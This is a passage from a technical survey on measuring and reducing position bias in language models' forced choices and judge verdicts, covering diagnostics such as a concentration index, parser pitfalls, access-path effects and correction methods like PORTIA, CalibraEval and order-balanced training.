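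The distance between the switching points measures b in dollars. If they coincide, order has no effect, and the model is indifferent only at that sum. If they are far apart, the model has a preference at most of the sums between them, even though its averaged choices split evenly. If the model never switches, the range of sums may be too narrow, or the model may be answering by position, which in some cases results from how the experimenter accesses it.

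This test works at temperature 0, with one answer per order at each step. It needs an option that can vary by degrees, such as a price, a probability or a number of people. For other options, the experimenter can add something small, such as $100 to a car, and compare the car plus $100 with a holiday. If the $100 changes a locked answer, d was already close to the point where the preference overcomes the bonus.

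### Sampling at a higher temperature

Raising the temperature can reveal a preference without changing the options, but it helps only up to a point. The table shows this by extending an example from Yin and colleagues, who set the random noise to 0.4. It lists how often the model chooses the better option across both orders at different noise levels.

| Noise in either direction | Share for the better option |
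|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 62.5% |
| 0.3 | 66.7% |
| 0.4 | 62.5% |
| 1.0 | 55% |

Order decides every answer when there is too little noise, and the answers approach a coin toss when there is too much. The choice formula has a similar optimum between these extremes. When the preference gap d is small, the most efficient temperature is about 0.4 × b, where b is the order bonus and both b and d are measured at temperature 1. An 80% chance of detecting the preference at the 5% level then requires roughly 18 × (b/d)² answers, half in each order. If b is 2 and d is 1, that is about 70 answers at a temperature of 0.8. If b is 6 and d is 1, it is about 650 answers at a temperature of 2.4, compared with about 3,500 at temperature 1.

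Claude Opus 4.8 has no temperature setting, as Won and colleagues point out, so varying an option in steps is the practical test for that model. Higher temperatures also produce more unusable answers. Even at temperature 1, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on text other than the two letters in Buchanan and Foster's experiment.

When a provider reveals the probabilities of the letters, the log-odds from the two orders give d without sampling, even for a position-locked pair. Buchanan and Foster used this method on their open models, moving one portfolio in steps from worse to better than a fixed alternative. The corrected log-odds changed sign along every path they scored, so the models responded to the content throughout.

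None of these tests can prove that d is exactly 0. If 600 answers at temperature 1 split exactly evenly and b is 2, the 95% interval for d runs from about −0.25 to 0.25, so on content alone the model could choose a given option anywhere from 44% to 56% of the time. Reporting that interval is more accurate than calling the model indifferent.

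## Finding a model that answers by position

When a model's choices average to an even split, you can often tell from the separate answers whether it was answering by letter. Won and colleagues developed a diagnostic for this in July 2026, after finding that a common measure of how firmly models hold their values gave its lowest scores to models that were answering by letter.

The study used 18 dilemmas about everyday work, written by one research group, each a choice between two values, such as candour and care. Nine models answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times with the options in each order. The prompts were in Korean, except in some later runs. Because the dilemmas cover only a small sample of a model's values, the results are better evidence of how the measurement fails than of what the models value.

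### The concentration index

For each dilemma, let P be the share of the 40 answers that chose one particular value, wherever it was listed. The concentration index is the mean of |P − 0.5| × 2 over all dilemmas. It is 1 if the model always chooses the same value within each dilemma and 0 if it splits evenly on every one. Auditors interpret a high index as commitment and a low one as neutrality.

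Here is how three ways of answering a dilemma would score.

| How the model answers | Value chosen when listed first | Value chosen when listed second | P | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks this value | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | about 10 of 20 | about 10 of 20 | about 50% | 0.125 on average |
| Always answers "B" | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 50% | 0 |

A coin tosser scores above zero because 40 tosses rarely split exactly 20 to 20. A model that always picks the same position scores lower, so it looks more neutral than a model that is indifferent between the options. Over 18 dilemmas, a coin tosser would usually score between 0.08 and 0.17, so an index far below that range is a warning sign that the model may be answering by position.

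The same arithmetic applies to questions with more options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the answer options of 400 legal questions without the questions, and put the correct answer in each of the four places in turn. A model that ignores content must average exactly 25%, however strongly it favours one place. Amazon's Nova Pro clearly favoured one place and averaged 27.1%, which was not distinguishable from chance. Anthropic's Sonnet had the strongest position bias but still scored clearly above chance, so a strong position bias does not mean that a model ignores the content. A score of 25% has a definite meaning here because the questions have correct answers, so 50% on a dilemma, which has no correct answer, can't be interpreted the same way.

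### Three models with low scores

Won and colleagues count a dilemma as locked if the model's majority letter is the same in both orders.

| Model | Concentration index | Locked dilemmas, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
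| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 | 18 |

DeepSeek answered "B" 95% of the time and locked on every dilemma. A model that gave "B" 95% of the time regardless of content would score about 0.05 on the index, close to DeepSeek's 0.06. The low scores of the last three models are therefore not enough to show that they have weak values.

Sonnet's average of 0.48 combines two very different groups of dilemmas. It scored 0.87 on the nine where it did not lock and 0.09 on the nine where it did. Opus was also split, scoring 0.62 on its seven unlocked dilemmas and 0.17 on the others.

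The index and the locked share have a correlation of −0.986, but Won and colleagues say this follows from how the two measures work and isn't a finding. If a dilemma is locked, each value wins at least 11 of the 20 answers in one order and at most nine in the other, so it gets between 11 and 29 of the 40 answers and the dilemma can't score above 0.45. Unlocked dilemmas can score up to 1, so a model with more locked dilemmas will almost inevitably have a lower index. If a model were perfectly firm on its unlocked dilemmas and perfectly locked on the rest, its index would equal 1 minus its locked share.

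The correlation is still −0.966 without DeepSeek and −0.991 without the four Anthropic models. It therefore does not depend on a few models, as expected of a relationship built into the measures. These checks are not independent evidence that position bias caused the low scores.

### How many locks chance produces

An indifferent model can also lock by luck. If it answers 20 times in one order by coin toss, it gives ten of each letter 17.6% of the time. "A" therefore has the majority 41.2% of the time, and so does "B". The chance that the same letter has the majority in both orders is

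2 × 0.412² = 0.339.

A model that tossed a coin on all 18 dilemmas would lock on about six. It would lock on at least nine about 12% of the time and on at least 11 about 2% of the time. Won and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek and Opus have a real position lock but that Sonnet is undetermined. By this comparison, Sonnet's nine locks could be due to chance.

The comparison is too generous to Sonnet, though, because it assumes that the model was indifferent on every dilemma. Sonnet averaged 0.87 on the unlocked dilemmas, so at most about two of them could have been near-even. Adding the nine locked dilemmas gives at most 11 on which it could have chosen at random. Random choices would lock about four of those 11 on average, and would lock nine or more only about once in 600 experiments. Sonnet's answers probably did depend on order, even though the raw count of locks doesn't show it.

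### Testing the letters instead

The majority vote is a weak test because 11 "B"s out of 20 give the same result as 20 out of 20. Counting all the letters for a dilemma uses much more of the data. If order has no effect, each letter comes up about 20 times whatever the model prefers, with no more random variation than coin tosses.

Opus answered "B" all 40 times on one dilemma. This counts as a single lock under the majority vote, meaning that the same letter won in both orders, and coin tosses would produce a lock a third of the time. But the chance that 40 coin tosses all give the same letter is about 1 in 550 billion, so one such dilemma is enough to show that order affects a model's answers.

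For a single dilemma, a split of 27 to 13 is significant at the 5% level. For 18 dilemmas, 30 to 10 is a safer threshold because it accounts for the number of tests. The test can miss weaker effects, since a model that gives one letter 65% of the time would reach 30 out of 40 only about one time in eight.

Won and colleagues suggest testing the letter split or collecting more answers. More answers would help the letter test but make the majority vote less informative about an indifferent model. With 100 answers in each order, ties are rarer, so a model answering at random would lock onto the same letter in both orders on 42% of dilemmas instead of 34%. This share approaches 50% as the number of answers grows.

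A significant letter split shows that order changed the answers, but the model may still have a fragile preference.

### False locks from reading the answers wrongly

Won and colleagues also found a lock that their own software had created. On a dilemma between pleasure and discipline, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of its 39 recorded answers, writing in one that it could not reduce the choice to A or B. When an answer didn't have the expected form, the original program took any "A" or "B" in the text as the choice, even in an error message. It therefore extracted letters from refusals, which made the dilemma appear locked.

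They then changed the rule to accept only responses that begin with A or B. The dilemma now had 13 valid answers and no longer looked locked. But a different Haiku dilemma did look locked under the new rule, so the model's total was one both before and after the correction.

An earlier, more serious parsing problem gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an index of 0.11, which would have made it the second most "neutral" model in the study. When the researchers collected the answers again through another route, the index was 0.80. They found the problem only because they had kept the models' raw text.

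*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that its parser counted replies such as "AB" and "." as choices of the first option. The program had stored raw text only for the answers it excluded, so nobody can now tell how often this happened. The first option was still the least chosen, at 31.8% against an expected 33.3%. Since the error added to the first option's count, it could only have made this shortfall look smaller.

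Strict rules differ in what they accept. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) counts an explanation that ends with a clear final letter as an answer, while Won and colleagues' rule would reject it. Under their rule, an English refusal that begins with the word "A" could also be mistaken for a choice. An experimenter should choose the rule before seeing the results, and read a sample of accepted and rejected answers.

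Excluding refusals can also give the two orders unequal weight, because a model may refuse more often when one value comes first. The experimenter should calculate each value's share of the answers separately for each order and average the two shares, instead of pooling the answers.

### The same model through different access paths

Won and colleagues tested the Anthropic models through the subscription-based command-line client, then repeated the measurements directly through the API, and then again with reasoning enabled.

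| Model and measure | Subscription client | Raw API | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, locked share | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Opus 4.8, index | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 5, locked share | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Sonnet 5, index | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Haiku 4.5, locked share | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Haiku 4.5, index | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Opus went from 11 locked dilemmas to seven and then four. The last four could be chance. With an index of 0.64, Opus could have been near-even on about seven dilemmas, and if it chose at random on those, it would lock at least four about 18% of the time. DeepSeek's index rose from 0.06 to 0.63 when it was allowed to reason. The very low scores therefore described the models under particular settings, and an auditor who used only the subscription client would have reported Opus as nearly neutral.

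P barely changed for the two OpenAI models between their usual client and the raw API. The average shift was 0.01 for GPT-5.5 and 0.05 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.31 for Opus. But P shifted by about 0.25 for GPT-5.5 with a third client, so the effect depends on the combination of client and model.

One cause is the system prompt, the instructions that a client sends ahead of the user's question. When Won and colleagues added a typical agent's system prompt to raw API requests, P moved by an average of 0.17 for Opus and 0.13 for Sonnet. The prompt also ended Opus's refusals, which had made up 85 of 720 answers. Nothing else in the requests differed, so this is good evidence that a system prompt can change the choices. But the prompt did not bring Opus's API answers closer to those it gave in the subscription client, so the cause of the difference between the API and that client remains unknown.

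Won and colleagues think the client produced locks largely by suppressing reasoning. DeepSeek's result supports this, but the evidence for Opus is weaker. Even at the maximum effort setting, Opus 4.8 reasoned before only 127 of 720 answers, and it never reasoned on nine of the 18 dilemmas. A model can also avoid the lock without reasoning. Opus 5, a newer model, locked on at most one dilemma in English at every effort setting, including the two lowest, where it never reasoned.

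Other researchers have found that the access path affects a model's answers. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found that accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through APIs than through the corresponding chat interfaces, and agreement between repeated runs 2.1 points higher. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compared seven models' scores on psychological questionnaires and found lower hostility through the API. These results make it more plausible that the access path also affects a model's stated preferences, but neither study measured position locks.

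### Running the diagnostic

The procedure below follows the one that Won and colleagues propose, with the letter test in place of the majority vote.

1. Ask every question the same number of times in each order, and save the raw text with the order, labels and settings.
2. Extract the letters with a strict rule, and count refusals and unreadable answers separately for each order.
3. Test each question's split between letters. With 18 questions and 40 answers each, flag any split of 30 to 10 or more uneven.
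4. Compare the share of flagged questions with a limit set in advance. If its uncertainty interval extends above the limit, do not interpret a low index as neutrality.
5. Calculate the index again for the unflagged questions, and state how many there are. This describes only the questions that passed, so it can't replace the overall figure.
6. If many questions are flagged, repeat a sample of them through another access path or with reasoning enabled.

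Buecheler and colleagues use a quicker check for a whole model. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first product in about 97% of trials, so its pooled choice rate was near 50% for every sales claim they added. They excluded Llama from their comparisons between models. If a model responds to other claims, a 50% rate for one claim means only that this claim had no detectable effect.

Every published average should come with the share of locked questions and the letters they locked on. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) explain why with a formula. They ask each multiple-choice question in a balanced set of orders and record one answer per order. The unevenness of the letters across all answers then equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew, which is the unevenness of the letters among the flipped questions.

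With two options, if a model's choice flips when the options are swapped, it has picked the same position both times, which is a position lock. If 40% of questions lock and all of them lock on "B", then 70% of all answers are "B", because the answers to the other 60% of questions are split evenly between the two letters. If the locks were also split evenly, they would cancel out, as opposite flips do in the first-pick rate.

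The flip rate, which measures how many answers the order changed, and the skew also give different information. Across 41 open-weight models and model versions and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that the flip rate fell as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95), while the skew followed each model's separately estimated preference for particular letters. A high flip rate with little skew therefore suggests that a model was unsure of many answers, while a high skew suggests a consistent preference for one letter.

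The report should also give the number of refusals, the model version, the client, the reasoning setting, the language and the date.

### Disagreements that remain readable

Position locks make it hard to compare how firmly two models hold their values, but clear disagreements in direction can still be identified. Won and colleagues count a disagreement when P is above 0.6 for one model and below 0.4 for the other. A model that always answers "B" has a P of exactly 0.5, so it can't produce one. Two models answering at random would produce one on only about 1% of dilemmas.

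GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 clearly disagreed on ten of the 18 dilemmas, and Haiku and Grok-3 on eight. Opus and Sonnet were on opposite sides of 50% on seven, but only two of these differences passed the margin for a clear disagreement. Raising the margin to 0.16 reduced the number of clear disagreements across all 36 pairs of models from 136 to 113, so most of them do not depend on the exact threshold.

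A lack of disagreement between models is harder to interpret. DeepSeek never disagreed in direction with any of the other eight models, because its answers were locked to position and left it near 50% on every dilemma. Differences in strength are also unreliable when two models lean the same way, since a larger order bonus can make an equally strong preference look weaker.

Even clear disagreements apply only to the conditions tested. When Won and colleagues translated the 18 dilemmas into English, each of the eight models they retested changed sides on two to six of them. Comparing one model's Korean answers with another's English answers could therefore show disagreements caused by the language of the prompt.

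## Reducing the bias in the model's answers

An experimenter can try to make the model's answers depend less on order, instead of correcting for it afterwards. They can let the model reason, reword the prompt, adjust the model's probabilities or train it. In the choice formula, these changes work if they shrink the order bonus b or widen the utility gap d. But a change can also lower the flip rate without improving the model's judgment, for example by turning flips into ties, so the experimenter has to check accuracy as well as consistency.

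### Reasoning before the answer

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared small Qwen 3 models as judges with and without thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before its verdict. They tested the 4-billion-parameter model with six possible distortions, including swapping the order of the answers, claiming that most people preferred one answer, and padding the worse answer. Its verdicts stayed the same about 91% of the time with thinking and 85% without. For swapped order alone, the figures were 91.3% and 83.4%. The table breaks these down by type of question in RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

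| Questions | Consistent, no thinking | Consistent, thinking | Accuracy, no thinking | Accuracy, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 72.8% | 80.0% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 88.9% | 93.4% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Maths and code | 76.4% | 96.4% | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Consistency rose on the questions where accuracy rose, and stayed the same on ordinary chat questions, where the judge was already accurate. This suggests that thinking widened d by helping the judge work out which answer was better. The results do not show that b became smaller.

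Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used a different measure and seem to find the opposite. They converted the probabilities of a judge's possible answers into a preference score between 0 and 1, then compared the scores from the two orders. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's scores differed by 0.086 on average when it wrote a short explanation first and by 0.087 when it did not. The average squared difference, which gives large differences more weight, was 0.083 with the explanation and 0.037 without. This squared difference was lower without an explanation in every pairwise setting they tested, for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

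When GPT-4o wrote an explanation, the average difference and the average squared difference were almost equal. That happens when nearly every difference is close to 0 or 1, so GPT-4o must have reversed its verdict almost completely on about 8% of the pairs and barely changed it on the rest. Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this to sharpening, in which the judge commits to one line of reasoning and its probabilities move towards 0 or 1. Lowering the temperature has much the same effect. The table shows how two pairs in the choice formula change when the temperature falls from 1 to 0.2.

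| Pair | Chance of x in each order, temperature 1 | Difference | Chance of x in each order, temperature 0.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 2, b = 1 | 95% and 73% | 22 points | 100% and 99% | 1 point |
| d = 1, b = 2 | 95% and 27% | 68 points | 100% and 1% | 99 points |

The average difference rises only from 45 points to 50, but the average squared difference nearly doubles. At both temperatures, the most probable answer flips on the second pair but not on the first. Reasoning can therefore reduce the number of flips by widening d, as in the Qwen results, and still make the remaining flips more extreme. The kind of reasoning also differed. Jayarao and colleagues used a mode built into the model, while Wang, Zhang and Choi asked for a brief explanation.

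The 2026 evidence is mixed. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge long texts, it flipped more often with reasoning than without, on both stories and medical reviews. GPT-5.4 also had a high flip rate at high reasoning effort on Mazur's benchmark. In these tasks the answers are nearly identical or the choice is partly a matter of taste, so there may be little to reason about. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the reasoning effort of the open gpt-oss models, which scored answers by choosing from a list of possible scores, and measured how much the order of that list affected the results. More effort did not steadily reduce the bias or consistently bring the scores closer to human ones.

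Reasoning also makes d harder to measure. The letter probabilities depend on the explanation the model has just written, so the experimenter needs to sample several explanations in each order.

### Instructions, ties and separate scores

Telling a judge to ignore the order is not enough on its own, though it is easy to do and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends it. Wang, Li and colleagues included such an instruction in their 2023 prompt, and their judges still had a strong position bias. Wang, Zhang and Choi told judges to avoid position biases in their pairwise prompts, yet Llama 3.1 8B's preference scores differed by more than 0.3 between orders when it had to pick a winner. These studies do not show whether the instruction helped a little, because that would require comparing the same prompt with and without it.

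An experimenter can also tell the model that the order is random. This might help if the model treats being listed first as a sign of quality, but there is no obvious reason it would weaken a preference for the letter "B". The statement has to be true, and the experimenter must measure b again with the new wording because b depends on the prompt.

Letting the judge declare a tie does not remove the effect of order. On RewardBench, with explanations, GPT-4o's average difference between orders was 0.086 when it had to pick a winner and 0.085 when it could also declare a tie, while Llama's rose from 0.357 to 0.683. A tie option also changes what the flip rate measures, because undecided pairs are left out, as they were for MiMo V2 Pro. The option suits a judge whose users accept ties. In preference elicitation, it lets a model report indifference, but also lets it avoid hard choices.

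A model can score the two answers in one prompt or in separate prompts. When Llama scored both answers in one prompt, the average difference between orders fell from 0.357 to 0.199, while GPT-4o's stayed about the same (0.086 and 0.090). Scoring each answer in its own prompt removes the order of the answers but produces many ties. When the models scored without explanations, the most probable scores on a 9-point scale were equal on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama.

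The probabilities a model assigns to each possible score can often break these ties correctly. Wang, Zhang and Choi averaged each answer's possible scores, weighted by probability, and the answer with the higher average was the better one in 72% of GPT-4o's ties and 69% of Llama's. With this method and no explanations, scoring answers separately was more accurate than pairwise choice for Llama (79.3% against 68.6%) but less accurate for GPT-4o (88.0% against 90.5%).

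Yagubyan points out that a judge can give decisive pairwise verdicts on answers whose separate scores barely differ. Either the comparison reveals a small difference that the scores miss, or the judge picks a winner because it must. Separate scores therefore don't measure the same thing as pairwise verdicts, and they can have an order bias of their own. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, changing the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores changed the results. For strongly biased judges, scores averaged over several random orders were clearly closer to human scores than those from a single fixed order, and about three orders gave most of the gain.

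### Merging the answers

Li, Wang and colleagues tried to remove the bias in 2023 by changing how the judge reads the answers. Their system, PORTIA, works in three steps:

1. It splits each answer into segments at sentence boundaries, usually three, and interleaves them, so that the judge reads the start of one answer next to the start of the other.
2. It asks for a verdict with each answer leading, and returns the verdict if the two agree.
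3. If they disagree, it searches for split points that give matching segments the most words in common, and asks again in both orders. If the verdicts still disagree, it returns nothing.

PORTIA only requires sending prompts to the model, so it works with commercial models. Across six judges and 11,520 comparisons, it raised consistency for every judge and prompt format tested. GPT-4's consistency rose from 93.4% to 97.0% when it named the better answer, and Claude 2's from 28.3% to 83.3%. PORTIA did little for Qwen when it had to express its preference as one number on a scale. Qwen preferred the second answer on more than 90% of these examples, with or without PORTIA, and its consistency rose only from 8.1% to 9.4%. Coding questions, where the parts of an answer depend closely on one another, accounted for the largest share of failures.

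Some of the gain in consistency comes from asking the judge again. A judge that tossed a coin would agree with itself on 50% of the pairs at the first attempt and on 75% after a second, without judging any better. Agreement with people is therefore better evidence, but it was tested on only 80 questions. GPT-3.5 matched the majority of five human judges on 51 questions with PORTIA and 44 without it, and GPT-4 did so on 52 with it and 48 without. PORTIA cannot split short options such as "a car", so it is not useful for most preference elicitation.

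### Adjusting the probabilities

In *CalibraEval*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2024) leave the prompt as it is and correct the judge's probabilities. They need the probabilities of the letters and a sample of pairs, but no human verdicts. For each pair they collect the probability of "A" in three layouts: the usual one, the ordinary swap, and one that lists the texts in the opposite order but leaves each text its original letter. They then look for a function that converts the observed probability of "A" into a corrected one and meets two conditions:

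- The corrected probabilities of "A" in the usual layout and the ordinary swap add up to 1, because "A" stands for opposite texts.
- The corrected probability stays the same when only the listing order changes.

A function that always returns 50% would meet both conditions perfectly but would destroy all the information about preferences. The method therefore includes a third term that favours a difference between the corrected probabilities for the usual and swapped layouts. It also requires that a higher observed probability never becomes a lower corrected one.

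If b is the same for every pair, the right function subtracts b from the log-odds of "A". But the function always gives two pairs with the same observed probability the same correction, even if one pair has good options and the other has poor ones. Yin and colleagues found that b can have opposite signs in those two cases, and the same correction would then be wrong for at least one of them. Li, Chu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks. The method cannot be used when a provider hides the letter probabilities, and it has little information to use when reasoning has pushed them close to 0 or 1.

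Order bias is easier to correct than biases tied to the text itself, because an experimenter can swap two answers without changing their words but cannot shorten an answer without changing it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that comparisons alone cannot separate an answer's quality from a judge's preference for features such as elaborate writing, so any correction relies on an assumption. Across 15 judges, the preference for longer answers was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones, so the paper recommends testing each judge.

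### Training on both orders

Developers also train judges to be less sensitive to order. This matters beyond evaluation because developers often use judges' verdicts as rewards when training other models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists position bias among the weaknesses of that approach.

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the judge produces many verdicts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A common version compares each verdict's reward with the average of its group. If a judge always answers "A" and each order of a pair forms its own group, every verdict in a group gets the same reward, which equals the average, so the judge learns nothing. *J4R* (2025) solves this by putting both orders in one group. The average reward is then one half, so training encourages "A" where it is right and discourages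 it where it is wrong.

A judge rewarded only for consistency could earn the full reward by always picking the longer answer, since it would give the same verdict in both orders. *J1* (2025) therefore rewards a judge only when it is correct in both orders. One of its judges, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was right about 58% of the time in each order of one test. It was right in both orders on 43.9% of the pairs, flipped on 28.7%, and must have been wrong in both on the remaining 27.4%. If training had turned every flip into a consistent mistake, the flip rate would have fallen to zero while accuracy fell to 43.9%. The share of pairs right in both orders would not have risen, so it is a better check for this failure than the flip rate.

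*MJ1* (2026) also combines rewards for consistency and correctness, to train judges of images and text. It skips any example on which all 32 original verdicts are wrong, so that the judge cannot earn rewards there for format alone. Its consistency check swaps the answers and exchanges their names in the reasoning the judge has already written. This tests whether the verdict follows the reasoning, but the judge might have reasoned differently if it had seen the other order from the start.

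A "consistency reward" does not always reward giving the same verdict when the answers' order changes. In *FairJudge* (2026), the reward for pairwise comparisons depends on whether the verdict agrees with known scores for the two answers.

A simpler approach is to randomise the order of the two answers during training, as *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) does. The resulting judge was stable across orders. Another judge, RRM-7B, scored 75.8% on one benchmark in the original order and 29.6% with every pair reversed, so it must have changed its choice on at least 46% of the pairs. But the two judges differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not show how much randomising contributed.

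Training may also fail to carry over to layouts the judge has not seen. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues suspected this of the judge they had trained on the ordinary swap. All of these methods need access to the model's weights, and rewards for correctness also need examples with known answers. J4R used about 10,000 pairs.

### A test of several corrections

In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (August 2026) compared several corrections. The models had to place a text on a ranked scale, such as a film review from "very negative" to "very positive", with some worked examples in the prompt. The researchers reversed the numbering of the scale, so that 1 meant "very positive", and measured how often the meaning of the model's answer changed (the flip rate). They also changed the order and placement of the examples. All ten leading models tested were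 sensitive to all three changes, with flip rates from 8.5% to 61.5%.

They then tried the corrections on Qwen3-8B. The table shows the change from its normal procedure, in percentage points.

| Change | Accuracy | Flips when the numbering reverses |
|---|---|---|
| PriDe (divides out the model's average preference for each label) | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Contextual Calibration (adjusts for the model's answer to an empty input) | −2.9 | +3.3 |
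| Averaging over both numberings | −1.1 | no longer measurable |
| Comparing the text with one example at a time | −8.9 | +27.8 |
| Comparing within a list in a single prompt | −0.7 | −18.1 |

Neither probability correction reduced the flips. One of them, PriDe, comes from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues' study of label bias. Comparing within a list reduced the bias considerably but did not eliminate it, and asking directly for a ranked list cut accuracy by 27.6 points. Thinking mode raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 3.0 points, but the model flipped 9.4 points more often when the numbering changed. It became 18 to 21 points less sensitive to moving the examples, so one change can reduce one kind of order bias and increase another.

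Good prompt settings also did not transfer reliably between models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues chose the settings that made Qwen3-8B least sensitive to the numbering and applied them to three other models. Compared with Qwen3-8B, flips were 5.4 points more common on Ministral-3-8B and 2.9 points more common on Gemma3-12B, but 2.8 points less common on Granite-4-8B.

This is good evidence against copying a remedy from one model to another without testing it. It is weaker evidence about forced choices, because reversing a rating scale differs from swapping two answers, and the corrections were tested on only one small model. Those corrections did not include CalibraEval.

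### When to reduce the bias

If the bias b is small compared with the differences that matter, asking in both orders and averaging is enough. When the letter probabilities are available, averaging them before choosing a winner is better than combining the verdicts from the two orders. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared these methods with a tie option and explanations. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 73.1% when they averaged first and 56.7% when they combined the verdicts. GPT-4o, which changed its answer less often when the order was swapped, gained only 0.3 points from averaging first.

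Reducing the bias is worthwhile when order overrides content on many pairs, because averaging the two orders then leaves most of those pairs near 50%. It is also worthwhile when a system can make only one request per pair, or when the verdicts will train another model. For questions with a right answer, it is sensible to try reasoning first. Reasoning improved the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge and took 1.5 to 2.5 times the computation, about the same as asking in both orders. But that judge still changed its verdict on about 9% of the pairs when the order was swapped, so reasoning does not remove the need to ask in both orders. After any change, the experimenter should repeat the swap test on the same pairs and report the share the model judges correctly in both orders.

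Preference elicitation requires more caution because, without right answers, experimenters cannot tell whether a change improved the model's choices or only altered them. If a model prefers a car when it reasons first and money when it does not, the experimenter should report both results. Training a model to be consistent may also change the preferences being measured.
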